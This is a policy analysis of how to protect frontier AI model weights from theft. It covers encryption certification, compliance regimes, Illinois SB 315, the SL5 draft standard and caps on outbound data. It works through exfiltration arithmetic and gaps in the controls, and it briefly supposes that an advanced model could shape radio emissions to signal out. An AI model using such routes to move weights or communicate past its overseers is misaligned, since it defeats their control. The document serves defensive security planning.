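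NIST could shorten the process, and the White House ordered it to revise its procedures by 19 December 2026 to speed up validations. In 2024 it issued interim certificates, which lasted two years instead of five because the lighter review gave "reduced assurance", according to atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*. atsec thought at the time that the queue had much improved, but Lawlor concluded a year later that the measures had not cut waiting times significantly. Automating tests to speed up validation would strengthen the case for approved products, but if NIST instead reads reports less carefully, the company would still have to wait and its certificate would provide less assurance.

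Unlike an agency, a private company can install a patch without anyone's permission. It could encrypt a link in two layers, using an approved device for one and a current commercial product, patched on the day a fix appears, for the other. An attacker would have to defeat both. NSA would not register this arrangement, because both layers have to come from its list, but that matters little to a company with no classified data. A law that required two certified layers and forbade any change to them would prohibit this arrangement and probably leave the weights less safe.

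## Judging what a certificate proves and who should issue it

Testers who certify encryption may examine only a small part of the system, and they do so before the company installs it. A certificate may therefore be weak evidence about how safe the weights are, even though a law that requires certified encryption relies on it.

### What the laboratory tests

A vendor that wants a FIPS 140-3 certificate first draws a boundary around the part of its product that encrypts data and holds keys, and a laboratory then tests what is inside. The boundary may be the metal case of a key-storage device or a single software library.

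The testing laboratory runs the module on inputs that NIST supplies, and NIST compares the outputs with the correct ones. Testers also read the design documents and source code, and check that the module tests itself when it starts and can erase its keys. The physical tests depend on the level. A Level 2 module must show visible signs of tampering, and a Level 3 module must erase its keys when someone opens its cover.

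Comparing outputs catches gross errors quickly, because a small mistake in AES scrambles the whole output, but it is poor at catching rare faults. If a fault affects one input in a billion, 10,000 tests have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it.

Guessable keys are worse because they produce no wrong outputs. Suppose a design error leaves a device able to generate only 2<sup>40</sup> different keys, about a trillion. The device would encrypt and decrypt correctly with each of them, but a computer testing a billion keys a second could try them all in 18 minutes. To catch the error, someone has to study how the device generates random numbers. NIST does ask vendors for evidence of this, but the result depends on how carefully reviewers examine it.

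The laboratory also takes the standard as given, so it would have passed a module that implemented Dual_EC_DRBG, the suspect random-number generator, exactly as NIST had published it.

Suppose now that a company buys a storage system for its checkpoints, and that the encryption module inside has a Level 3 certificate. The laboratory did not look at any of the following:

- An administrator leaves encryption off on one volume, or keeps an outdated setting for the sake of old software. The certificate applies only if the operator follows the security policy, a document that the vendor publishes with the module.
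- The training software writes a temporary copy of the weights to a local disk that is not part of the storage system.
- The module gives a data key to a server that has logged in correctly, and the server's software writes the key to a log file.
- The company runs the module on a different operating system from the one in the laboratory. The vendor may declare that it still works there, but NIST makes no claim about it.

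Key handling probably matters most for weights, because a Level 3 module will accept requests made with a stolen server login just as a Level 1 module will.

Vendors' wording can hide these limits. "FIPS-compliant" usually means the vendor believes its product meets the standard. "Uses FIPS-validated encryption" can be true of a product that also keeps unencrypted copies elsewhere. A buyer should ask for the certificate number and compare the certified version with the one running.

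Other checks cover more of the system than the certificate does. The table compares the certificate with registration under CSfC and with a hired team that tries to steal the weights.

| Question | FIPS 140-3 certificate | CSfC registration | Attempted theft by a hired team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the module encrypt correctly? | Yes, as far as the tests reach | Relies on the certificate | Rarely tested |
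| Is encryption switched on for this copy? | No evidence | The customer has declared it and NSA has checked the form | Yes, if the team finds the copy |
| Who can get the key? | Only how the module identifies its operators | Partly, through the rules of the design | Yes, for the routes the team tries |
| Has anything changed since? | No evidence | Checked at renewal, typically after a year | No evidence |

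A private company can buy certified modules and hire the team, but it can't register with NSA.

### Why unvalidated encryption counts as none

NIST's position that unvalidated encryption is equivalent to plaintext seems implausible as a claim about codebreaking. If a company encrypts a drive with a carefully written but unvalidated open-source implementation of AES-256, a thief who steals the drive will almost certainly learn nothing. But if an agency lost the same drive with controlled unclassified information on it, the agency would have to treat the data as exposed.

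NIST's position makes more sense as a rule about evidence. Good and bad encryption both turn a file into what looks like random noise. A buyer can compare products on speed and price but can't see whether a product's keys are guessable, and a vendor with a bad product will still call it good. If untested products could earn partial credit, vendors would argue for it, and the government would have to find the flaw before it could refuse. Under NIST's rule, the vendor must instead provide the evidence by having the product tested.

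The government's approval requirement sometimes excludes sound encryption, such as a product whose vendor has just fixed a flaw but has not yet had the new version approved. That is tolerable for an institution with thousands of offices and few cryptographers.

But a frontier developer can hire people to judge encryption. Its regulators and customers usually can't judge it themselves, and they can't see inside the developer's systems either. So the reasoning behind NIST's rule better supports outsiders asking for a certificate than the company's engineers relying on one.

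The rule that unvalidated encryption counts as no protection also doesn't imply that validated encryption protects the data. Most of the routes to the weights that RAND lists stay open even if a company sets up two approved layers of encryption correctly.

### The checkbox objection

Security specialists often complain that an organisation with a checklist stops thinking once it has ticked every item. One expert made this complaint to Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of US security rules in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards. Others said that detailed rules ignore how much sites differ. A security manager who worked under the rules for contractors with classified information disagreed, and said those rules were easier to understand and follow because they were unambiguous.

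Payment cards provide the clearest support for the complaint. The card industry's own standard relies partly on automatic scans for weaknesses in a company's network. Independent researchers found that some scanning tools did not consistently detect known vulnerabilities, and that companies had received certificates with serious weaknesses unresolved. The companies may well have believed they were secure.

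Checklists also go out of date. The Department of Homeland Security had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plants found the standards no longer applied to them. The electricity industry wrote its own standards, and a government review found that they left out some practices a leading standards body recommends.

On the other side, audits found security failures in two US programmes that relied on self-assessment. In the early years of the US health-privacy rules, the government relied mainly on hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations to assess themselves. When it audited a sample of them, it found widespread failures, and many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department at first let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity. In 2019 auditors found contractors without multifactor authentication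 (a second proof of identity besides the password) and with poor protection for sensitive data. The department now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment before they win a contract.

These audits compare rules with and without compliance checks, so they are strong evidence for checking but much weaker evidence that the rules themselves prevent theft. A contractor could have every required safeguard in place and still lose its files to a bribed administrator.

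A study of whether certification reduces breaches would be more informative. Mitch and colleagues could not firmly conclude which regimes produce the best security because so little data on regulated firms' security is public. Breach counts could also mislead. Suppose certified firms suffer ten breaches and detect eight, because the rules make them keep good logs, while similar uncertified firms suffer twenty and detect five. The certified firms would look worse in the published figures. Such figures would be even less useful for model weights, since most operations by capable states never become public.

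Nobody knows how much a certificate lowers the risk that a state steals a company's weights. The case for certification therefore has to rest on the more modest finding that firms neglect even basic security measures when they assess their own compliance.

### What made rules effective

According to Mitch and colleagues, a regime needs clear requirements, a body with enough authority and staff, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. Where one of these was weak, fewer firms complied and security gaps were more common.

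The electricity industry's standards were voluntary for years, and some companies did not fully follow them. The industry group that wrote the standards asked Congress for legal powers and got them in 2005. The health regulator had legal powers but too few staff. Its investigative staff fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, at one point to 60 investigators for more than a million organisations, or about one for every 17,000. A regulator with 60 investigators could assign ten to each of six frontier developers, which is a reason to expect close supervision to be far easier in AI than in health care.

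The nuclear regulator has the strongest enforcement power because nobody can run a reactor without its licence. It collects performance reports from the plants and sends more inspectors to those with recurring problems. Still, most regulators in the study used penalties sparingly, preferring to give a firm a list of corrections and a deadline. Their auditors often acted as advisers.

The chemical rules show how a regulator can avoid the checkbox problem, though their approach has drawbacks. They set 18 security objectives, such as deterring theft, and let each facility decide how to meet them. A fence requirement would make little sense for a university building that stores dangerous chemicals on an open campus, where controlled doors would give more protection. Similarly, a company that moves its weights on guarded, encrypted drives could meet a rule that nobody be able to read the weights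 in transit.

Flexible rules need a competent judge, because a firm can always claim that its cheap solution meets the objective. They also burden firms that can't write their own security plans, as small health-care providers found, but a frontier developer can write its own.

Mitch and colleagues turn these lessons into three possible regimes for AI companies but don't recommend one. They think the choice should depend on how dangerous policymakers believe the models to be and whether the market already gives companies enough reason to protect them.

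| Possible regime | Who runs it | Who has to join | How it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | An institute in the Commerce Department, under a new law | Every developer whose models pass a threshold of training computation | Inspections, incident reports, attacks by government teams |
| Authorization for federal use | An extension of FedRAMP, the approval programme for cloud services | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Outside assessors and regular scans |
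| Industry certification | A consortium of developers | Volunteers | Outside auditors and a public register |

They also describe a fourth option, which they expect to improve security only in some areas. It has no compliance regime, so companies regulate themselves and the government helps with intelligence, standards and testing.

The first regime comes closest to meeting the threat of weight theft. A developer that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model would have to meet detailed baseline rules as well as broad objectives, such as preventing sophisticated state actors from accessing or copying the weights. Teams from NSA or from CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, could attack the company to test whether it meets that objective. Staff could report violations confidentially. Fines for the worst failures would start at $10 million and grow by, for instance, $5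 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2 per cent of annual revenue. A company with revenue of $20 billion would reach its $400 million cap after 78 days.

Even this regime stops short of the top of RAND's scale. Mitch and colleagues would set its objectives at roughly SL3 and SL4, which do not cover states' top-priority operations, although they describe the regime's highest tier as a defence against states.

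The second regime has a gap. Federal agencies already use commercial models through government-approved cloud services. As Mitch and colleagues point out, this lets a developer sell to the government without applying the full set of controls to the systems on which it builds the model, where other copies of the weights may sit. Their version would cover the developer too, but only if it wanted government business.

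### Who should sign

Somebody has to decide whether a particular building or system is fit to hold the weights. That could be a government official, an outside auditor or the company's own head of security.

The SL5 draft standard gives the decision on buildings to the company. Thiergart and colleagues start from the government's rules for SCIFs and put the company's protected models and secrets in the place of classified information, and its own top level of vetting in the place of clearances. The chief security officer or a site security manager then serves as the accreditation authority. (Network encryptors would still need a FIPS certificate, which the company can't issue to itself.)

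This partly resembles government practice, since under CSfC the authorizing official also belongs to the organisation that runs the system. But NSA checks that official's registration and can refuse it, while nobody does the same for the company's security officer. The official's employer also doesn't lose customers to a rival if a data centre opens a month late.

Thiergart and colleagues had practical reasons for the choice. No government office accredits private buildings for a company's own secrets, so a standard that required government accreditation would be unusable today. They also want companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, and a security officer can act faster than an agency. The officer knows the system better than any outsider, and having one named person answer for the risk is useful.

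The health-care and defence audits are the main evidence against leaving it there. Their findings may not fully apply to frontier developers, which can afford some of the best security staff in the world, while many defence contractors are small firms with none. A rich company is more likely to fail because its chief executive goes ahead with a release after the security officer reports a problem. If that officer is also the accreditation authority, she could refuse to sign, but the chief executive sets her salary.

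An outside auditor is freer to refuse, though the company usually pays that auditor too. Illinois tried to address this in SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state Senate passed it, bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars the company from making payment depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report. These rules don't stop a company from hiring a different auditor the next year if the last one found too many problems.

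Auditors are also a security risk, because a foreign intelligence service would want to read a report on how somebody could steal the weights. The Illinois bill lets the company make auditors work on its premises and restrict their notes and copies. This is sensible, although a company could also use such restrictions to make a thorough audit difficult.

Government accreditors have the most authority. They can draw on secret knowledge of how states attack, and the law can make their refusal final. They can also be slow. When FedRAMP fell behind on approvals, some agencies used cloud services it had not authorized. An accreditor's legal authority can also lapse, as it did in 2023 when Congress let the legal basis for the chemical-plant security rules expire, so CISA can no longer enforce them. And a government that wants to use the models, or to see them before anyone else, has its own interests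 at stake when it decides whether a company may keep them.

FIPS validation already avoids some of these problems by dividing the work. The vendor pays the laboratory but the government issues the certificate, so hiring a lenient laboratory gains the vendor little. The same division would suit model weights. The security officer would sign for the system, an outside team would test it, and a public body would use the team's findings to decide whether to certify it. A company could adopt the first two steps now. The public body would need a legal basis, which it lacks as of late 2026.

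### Where US law and policy stand

SB 315 is the nearest thing to a legal duty to protect weights. From 2028, a company that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must publish a safety framework and comply with it. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), the signed Act requires the framework to describe, among other things, the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

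The word "unreleased" is ambiguous. It probably means weights that the company has not published for download, which would include those of a model that customers use through the company's own service. But the Senate's text also requires developers to state a model's "release date", which seems to mean the day the model became available to customers. A company could use that meaning to argue that its duty ends at launch, even though the weights are just as attractive to thieves afterward.

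The Act sets no minimum level of security. The company describes its own practices in a framework, which must also explain how it incorporates national and international standards. The auditor assesses whether the company has substantially complied with those practices and with the rest of that section. A company that wrote "we use FIPS-validated modules for all stored weights" into its framework would therefore give itself an enforceable duty to use them, a duty the encryption regimes themselves don't impose. The Act also gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vaguer wording.

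According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, the trade group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do the work. On weights, TechNet has the stronger argument. The Senate's text asks for auditors with experience of experts in the *safety* of frontier models, and a firm could meet that condition without employing anybody who can judge a key-management system. Such a firm may well rely on whatever is easiest to verify, for example a FIPS certificate. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise.

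The reporting rule has a larger gap. Under the Senate's text, a company has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and secretly used it for its own research, the company would apparently not have to report it. The government-run regime that Mitch and colleagues outline has the same 72-hour limit but applies it to unauthorized access and stolen data, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

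The penalties in Illinois are small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. The maximum is 0.6 per cent of revenue for the smallest company covered and negligible for the largest. The annual audit may have more effect than the fines. California and New York, which passed similar laws earlier, don't require one, and Illinois also makes companies publish the report. But companies may redact it to protect their cybersecurity, so the public probably won't be able to read the pages on weights.

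At the federal level, Executive Order 14409 created the voluntary previews of new models described earlier. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), declares a policy of protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". The sections that follow don't require developers to protect their weights or tell them how to store them. Agencies must strengthen their own systems, including national security systems. The attorney general must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which is a different crime from breaking into a computer to steal an AI model. The section on frontier models doesn't authorize any mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*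 interprets the order as continuing the government's largely voluntary approach, with more attention to security than before.

The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to supervise. That is a reasonable structure for auditing weight security, but the controls quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) concern what the models do. Companies will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical threats, and make sure the models don't hack other systems. None of the four commitments mentions stolen weights,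 so an auditor could report that every control was working at a company whose weights had recently been stolen.

| Measure | Binding on AI companies? | Theft of weights | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for large developers, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Covered for "unreleased" weights, by practices the company chooses | An outside auditor whom the company hires |
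| Executive Order 14409 | No | A policy aim, with no duty attached | Nobody |
| White House accord | No | Not mentioned | An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee |

According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, though the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They could discuss protecting weights at those meetings without waiting for a new law. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, but any such law or regulation would need to be more specific than a promise of robust controls.

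## Writing a standard fitted to model weights

Lawmakers who want more than a promise of robust controls need already drafted clauses. The SL5 draft standard includes some for the hardest case, theft by the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues started from the government's rules and changed them where they didn't suit weights or couldn't work for a private company, so their choices are evidence of how much of the classified regime is worth copying.

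### What the draft keeps and changes

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue from which federal agencies choose their security controls. Many controls have blanks for each organisation to fill. Control SC-29, for instance, calls for diverse technology in certain components without naming them. The overlay names the network encryptors at a facility's boundary and requires at least two of them to come from different suppliers. A security team that already uses the catalogue can see what SL5 would change.

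The March 2026 text covers only measures that companies must start years ahead, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. A web edition of the standard, which Thiergart and colleagues updated in June, is still at version 0.1 and has 43 controls. The table sorts the main clauses by what they do to existing government practice.

| | Subject | Government practice | SL5 draft standard |
|---|---|---|---|
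| Keeps | Control catalogue | NIST SP 800-53 | Same text, with blanks filled and guidance added |
| Keeps | Cloud baseline | IL6, for data up to Secret | The full standard will build on it; the detailed mapping is still to come |
| Keeps | Links between sites | Rule of Two | Two encryptors in series, from different manufacturers |
| Keeps | Buildings | ICD 705 | The applicable parts of the same construction rules |
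| Tightens | Protected cabling | Required for unencrypted traffic leaving a SCIF | Required for all enclave traffic leaving the secure area, even if encrypted |
| Tightens | Encryptor certificate | FedRAMP requires FIPS validation | FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or higher |
| Replaces | Staff clearances | Government investigation | Five sensitivity levels that the company runs itself |
| Replaces | Accreditation | A government authority | The company's chief security officer or site security manager |
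| Replaces | Type 1 encryptors | NSA certification | FIPS 140-3 Level 3, with Type 1 possibly preferable where the government cooperates |
| Adds | Traffic between accelerators | Usually unencrypted inside an approved perimeter | Encrypted in hardware |
| Adds | Code near the weights | Approved programs, as each system's rules require | Only signed code on accelerators; no interactive programming inside an enclave |
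| Adds | Data leaving an enclave | No fixed limit | A hardware cap on speed |

The task force treats the classified rules as a base to build on, and IL6 would supply much of the finished standard. The task force's prototype, the *SL5 Control Catalog*, defines IL6 as four sets of controls: FedRAMP High, CNSSI 1253 (the selection for national security systems), an overlay for classified information, and FedRAMP+. Where two sets conflict, the one listed later applies. The prototype also has optional overlays, including "AI as Insider Threat" and "Distrust Construction Firms", for companies with particular concerns.

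The draft is stricter than current NSA practice on links between sites, because it requires the two layers to come from different manufacturers, while NSA reportedly accepts one manufacturer for both. Its cabling rule is also stricter. Agencies use a protected distribution system, which is hardened conduit with alarms, to send unencrypted traffic between nearby buildings. Thiergart and colleagues require one as a second barrier around traffic that is already encrypted.

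The rule is practical across a campus but hardly across a country, and the draft doesn't make clear where it stops applying. A researcher in a San Francisco office might query a model in an enclave several states away. If the answer still counts as enclave traffic until it reaches her, the company would need alarmed conduit for the whole distance. Thiergart and colleagues presumably don't intend that, since they include remote offices in their network and connect them by encrypted links. The next version should define "enclave traffic".

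Agencies can avoid the question of whether to encrypt traffic between accelerators because they control their buildings. Thiergart and colleagues want both a secure perimeter and encryption inside it, but they require a Level 3 certificate only for the encryptors at the edge of a facility, where approved devices are fast enough. For other uses they defer to the underlying frameworks and company policy, and CNSSI 1253 specifies FIPS-validated encryption for every component that supports it. The slow validation of network cards could therefore still become a problem inside the cluster once the mapping to IL6 is finished.

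### Type 1 devices and long-distance links

Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is sufficient against their stated attacker, or whether companies need Type 1 devices. Most private companies can't buy Type 1 equipment, so a standard that required it would depend on the government's help.

The question matters less because the full weights never cross the encryptors. Enclaves at different sites are not allowed to connect directly over a network, and any transfer too big for the outbound cap has to travel on encrypted drives. The encryptors protect research code, experimental results and any model outputs sent within the cap. A foreign intelligence service would want all of that, but breaking the encryption on the link wouldn't give it the model.

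The drives carry the whole model, but the draft specifies them less precisely than the cables. A company could apparently comply by sending two terabytes of weights on a drive with a Level 1 module and "appropriate physical safeguards", while its office traffic passes through two Level 3 devices. The next version could require Level 3 modules for the drives and a separate delivery route for the key.

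The doubts in the draft about whether encryptors can protect long-distance links from a state attacker matter more. If they can't, the rule about drives will stay, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this rule might make training one model across several sites infeasible. They speculate that sites could work separately and exchange results by courier once a day.

Couriers could carry enough data between sites. A hundred 30-terabyte drives hold three petabytes, and delivering them once a day averages about 280 gigabits per second. But accelerators that train a model together normally exchange results many times a minute, and each exchange by courier would take hours. Couriers would work only with a training method that lets each site work alone for a day, and nobody has shown that such a method would produce an equally good frontier model. A company that already trains across sites would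 therefore give up a lot by switching to couriers.

Using two encryptors in series also makes the link less reliable. The encryptors fail closed, so a broken one stops the traffic instead of letting it through unencrypted. If each is out of action for nine hours a year, the link will be down for about 18. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided how a company should build in spares.

### How slow the outbound line has to be

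The encryption regimes control who can read data but don't cap how much of it can leave. If the outgoing line has a physical speed limit, even an intruder who has taken over every machine in an enclave can't send the weights out faster than that limit. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap to work even when nobody notices the theft. They leave the limit to be set according to the model's size and the expected attacker.

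A model with N parameters stored at b bits each takes up N × b bits, so transferring it over a line that carries R bits per second takes N × b / R seconds. For a trillion parameters at 8 bits, the file is 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, or one terabyte. Transferring it at 10 megabits per second takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days.

A thief would compress the file first. Rounding each 8-bit number to 4 bits halves the transfer time, usually with a modest loss of quality. RAND advises assuming that the useful part of the file is ten times smaller than the whole. Rounding alone can't achieve that, since even one bit per parameter would make an 8-bit file only eight times smaller. The thief would also have to discard some parameters or find a cleverer encoding. Ten is therefore a cautious figure to plan with, though compression methods may improve during the theft.

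The table's last column shows how much text each cap lets through. A token is about four characters, or 32 bits as plain text, and a model answering one user might write 50 tokens a second.

| Cap | Whole file | Rounded to 4 bits | Ten times smaller | Text the cap allows, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mb/s | 9 days | 5 days | 22 hours | 310,000 |
| 1 Mb/s | 93 days | 46 days | 9 days | 31,000 |
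| 100 kb/s | 2.5 years | 1.3 years | 93 days | 3,100 |
| 10 kb/s | 25 years | 13 years | 2.5 years | 310 |

The company can also work out the cap from how long its weights need protecting. If it expects them to be worthless to a thief after three years, and assumes tenfold compression, the cap has to be about 8.5 kilobits per second, which is enough for only five simultaneous answers. RAND's option of 400 kilobytes an hour for research servers is about 0.9 kilobits per second, too slow for even one answer.

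So what matters is how much text the company needs to send out, which varies widely across three invented companies. One serves 100 million people a day and sends each of them 5,000 tokens. Another runs 10,000 AI agents on its own research around the clock, and 2% of the tokens they write leave the enclave. The third sends 20,000 tokens a day to each of its 5,000 cleared government users. Each company sets its cap at twice its average traffic to allow for busy hours, which leaves half the capacity idle on average. The thief uses only the idle half, so no user notices a delay.

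| Company | Text leaving per day | Cap | Time to steal the whole file | Time if ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | 2 terabytes | 370 Mb/s | 12 hours | 72 minutes |
| Automated research | 3.5 gigabytes | 640 kb/s | 290 days | 29 days |
| Classified customers | 0.4 gigabytes | 74 kb/s | 6.8 years | 8 months |

The public service sends out twice as much data every day as its model contains, so a cap on outgoing traffic that is high enough for normal business does little to stop a theft. Compressing the answers might make the traffic three or four times smaller, and a correspondingly lower cap would delay a theft by a day or so. Thiergart and colleagues' clause assumes that the weights are substantially larger than the outputs crossing the boundary. Where that is false, they require alternative controls but don't specify them.

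The company could divide the service among many enclaves. If 50 of them share the traffic equally, a thief who controls only one can send out 40 gigabytes a day through its idle capacity, and needs 25 days to steal the whole file or two and a half days to steal the compressed version. That is long enough for a good security team to notice something. But a thief who controls all 50 can take a different slice from each and again needs only 12 hours. Dividing the service also leaves the company with 50 copies to guard.

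Other companies can reduce the amount of data that leaves the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting a model's intermediate reasoning before sending out its answer, summarising results inside, and moving data-heavy systems into the enclave. Their most radical suggestion is for the strongest model to send out only high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models outside would carry out. A thousand such plans a day, at 2,000 tokens each, come to eight megabytes. A thief limited to eight megabytes a day would need 34 years to steal even the compressed weights. Redesigning the work this way adds more protection than any change of encryption product could, and it requires no certification.

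The cap protects only against theft over the line. Someone could still carry out a drive, which is why the two-person rule matters. The weights could also leak by radio, because electronic equipment gives off signals that a nearby receiver can pick up. Thiergart and colleagues worry that an advanced model might deliberately shape those signals to communicate. They require shielded racks that weaken emissions by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold reduction in power.

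A cap on outbound data is harder for an intruder to raise if the transmitter can only run slowly, because someone would have to enter the building to speed it up. Anthropic limits outbound data in its network, and an intruder who takes over the equipment enforcing such a limit could raise it. NIST's text for this control also requires a company to test whether data can get out, but the draft lets each company decide how often.

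### Other rules written for AI

Not every company needs protection against the most capable states, and few could achieve it soon. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls, adapted from the same NIST catalogue, to protect against organised criminals and insiders. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND designed them so that a company could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months.

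The number of controls is a poor measure of strictness because the SL5 draft leaves out everything a company could arrange quickly. The SL3 set has advantages as a legal minimum, since a regulator could require compliance within about a year and the leading companies are reportedly close to that level already. But SL3 is unlikely to stop a determined state.

NIST is working on its own overlays. In a January 2026 outline for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, NIST (2026) assumes they already have the catalogue's "moderate" set of controls in place, and asks readers whether that assumption is right. The SL5 draft instead builds on IL6, which includes the FedRAMP High set and the additions for classified data. A law that told developers to follow "NIST's AI overlays" could therefore set a far lower standard than lawmakers intended.

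A closer match may come from NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft that examines threats to the buildings where companies train and run models. So far it analyses the gaps and makes some basic recommendations. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft responds to the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for new standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST took comments until 25 September. The guidance is voluntary, but Mondaq expects that it could be included in federal contracts, as other NIST publications have been.

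NIST divides responsibility between the data centre's operator, its tenants and the owner of the model, though Mondaq notes that most of the measures fall on the operator. A standard for weights needs to settle this division, because many developers rent their machines. The operator can guard the doors and cables, but the developer should hold the encryption keys and approve the code. If a contract gave both jobs to the operator, its staff would become insiders the developer had never vetted. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats frontier training sites as a separate class, with foreign states and sophisticated insiders among the threats.

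Companies have also written rules for themselves. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows the companies' safety promises, criticised an earlier version of Anthropic's policy for not covering attacks by insiders with access to systems that process the weights. This exemption was probably wider than it looked, since many outsiders could gain the same access by hacking an insider. The same version promised protection against state-level theft at a later stage but didn't specify the measures. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the criticism may be out of date, but the exemption shows why a written standard should define who counts as an attacker before it lists any products.

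Any of these rules would be more convincing if it came with an attack test. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-tier attack testing second for cost-effectiveness, behind a shared hub of security resources. Three of the paper's authors work for a company that sells such tests, so their commercial ties do matter here. But RAND had independent reviewers look for bias, and the recommendation seems sensible anyway, because many teams can call their work a state-level test and buyers have no agreed way to compare the tests.

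### What protection costs research

The strongest objection to a strict standard is that it would slow the company down. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written soon after the release of GPT-4.5, former OpenAI policy researcher Brundage thinks that a company can bear the direct costs of staff and equipment more easily than the delay. If fewer employees can reach the weights, fewer can contribute to the project, and if a company splits its knowledge into compartments, fewer people look at each problem.

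By his estimate, no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a measure that halved the speed of research would be untenable. If a company has a three-month lead and its rivals keep their pace, security that slows its research by half erases the lead in six months, while security that slows it by a tenth takes two and a half years to do so. Slowing research by a tenth may be worthwhile to keep the weights from a foreign state, but the company would still lose ground to competitors that had done nothing. A rule that binds all of them at once removes most of that disadvantage, except against rivals abroad.

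Brundage would focus on protecting the weights, because few people need direct access to them and a data centre can limit how fast data moves through its cables. He thinks protecting a large share of a company's algorithmic secrets would cost too much. He compares weights to the private keys behind secure web browsing, which billions of people rely on but almost nobody handles directly. The comparison is imperfect, because a small device can hold a key while a frontier model fills many racks of computers, but it shows that a secret can be in constant use without being widely accessible.

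Some clauses of the SL5 draft do well on this test. The outbound cap, for instance, hardly hinders an interpretability researcher if her results are short. Other clauses suit weights badly. Soundproof walls stop people from overhearing a research discussion, but weights are too large to leak through speech. Thiergart and colleagues account for this by applying different parts of ICD 705 depending on whether a company is guarding only weights and keys or also its research.

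The rule on signed code will be harder for researchers to work under. They often work by changing a line, running it and looking at the result. Inside an enclave they would have to get each program tested and signed first, and if that took a day, a series of small experiments that now takes a morning would take weeks. Thiergart and colleagues would move most experiments to the wider network, where untested code may run in confined environments. That helps only with experiments that don't need the weights. For the rest, the company would have to build approved tools flexible enough that researchers rarely need to write new code.

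The access rule for buildings looks more expensive than its authors can have intended. All hardware and access points of the SL5 network have to be inside Red Zones, the hardened areas built to ICD 705. Only people at the highest sensitivity level, the custodians of the weights, may enter those areas without an escort. Read literally, this covers a researcher at an office terminal who never touches the weights. A company with 500 such researchers would need 50 custodians to escort them in groups of ten, or would have to make all 500 custodians, which defeats the purpose of having few. Limiting the rule to the rooms that contain the enclaves would keep most of the benefit. (The ban on cameras, microphones and video conferencing in Red Zones would still annoy everyone.)

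Stolen research could help an adversary build a comparable model, which is one argument against Brundage's narrow target and the reason the SL5 draft covers research and software. His view was more persuasive when know-how was mostly in the heads of people who changed jobs. If AI agents do most of the research on a closed network, more of the know-how will be in files that never leave it and may become easier to protect. But the people who direct the agents will still understand the important results, and they will carry that knowledge with them when they leave work.

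Brundage also thinks the cost will fall if companies don't each have to solve the problem alone. He wants public money for confidential computing and for open designs that let staff use and fine-tune a model without being able to take it. Both would help smaller developers, who can't afford to invent their own enclaves.

### Three companies, three standards

A company that mainly serves the public can't run that service under the SL5 draft, which forbids any connection to outside networks. It should first take an inventory of its weights, because Thiergart reported in 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware. Then it should adopt the SL3 controls. It should use approved encryption on stored copies and on every link that carries weights between regions, where the equipment is available and fast enough. The serving machines should use confidential computing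 and many separate enclaves, with alarms on unusual traffic.

The public service will still be the easiest place to steal from, so the company should decide which weights go there. It could keep its strongest model and all its training checkpoints in a closed enclave with a tight cap on outbound data, and sell a smaller model trained on the stronger one's answers, so that a thief who broke into the service would get only the smaller model. This would give up some revenue, and competition may not allow it for long, but a company that says a model is too dangerous to lose should be able to explain why it keeps a copy on a connection fast enough to send out all the weights in 12 hours.

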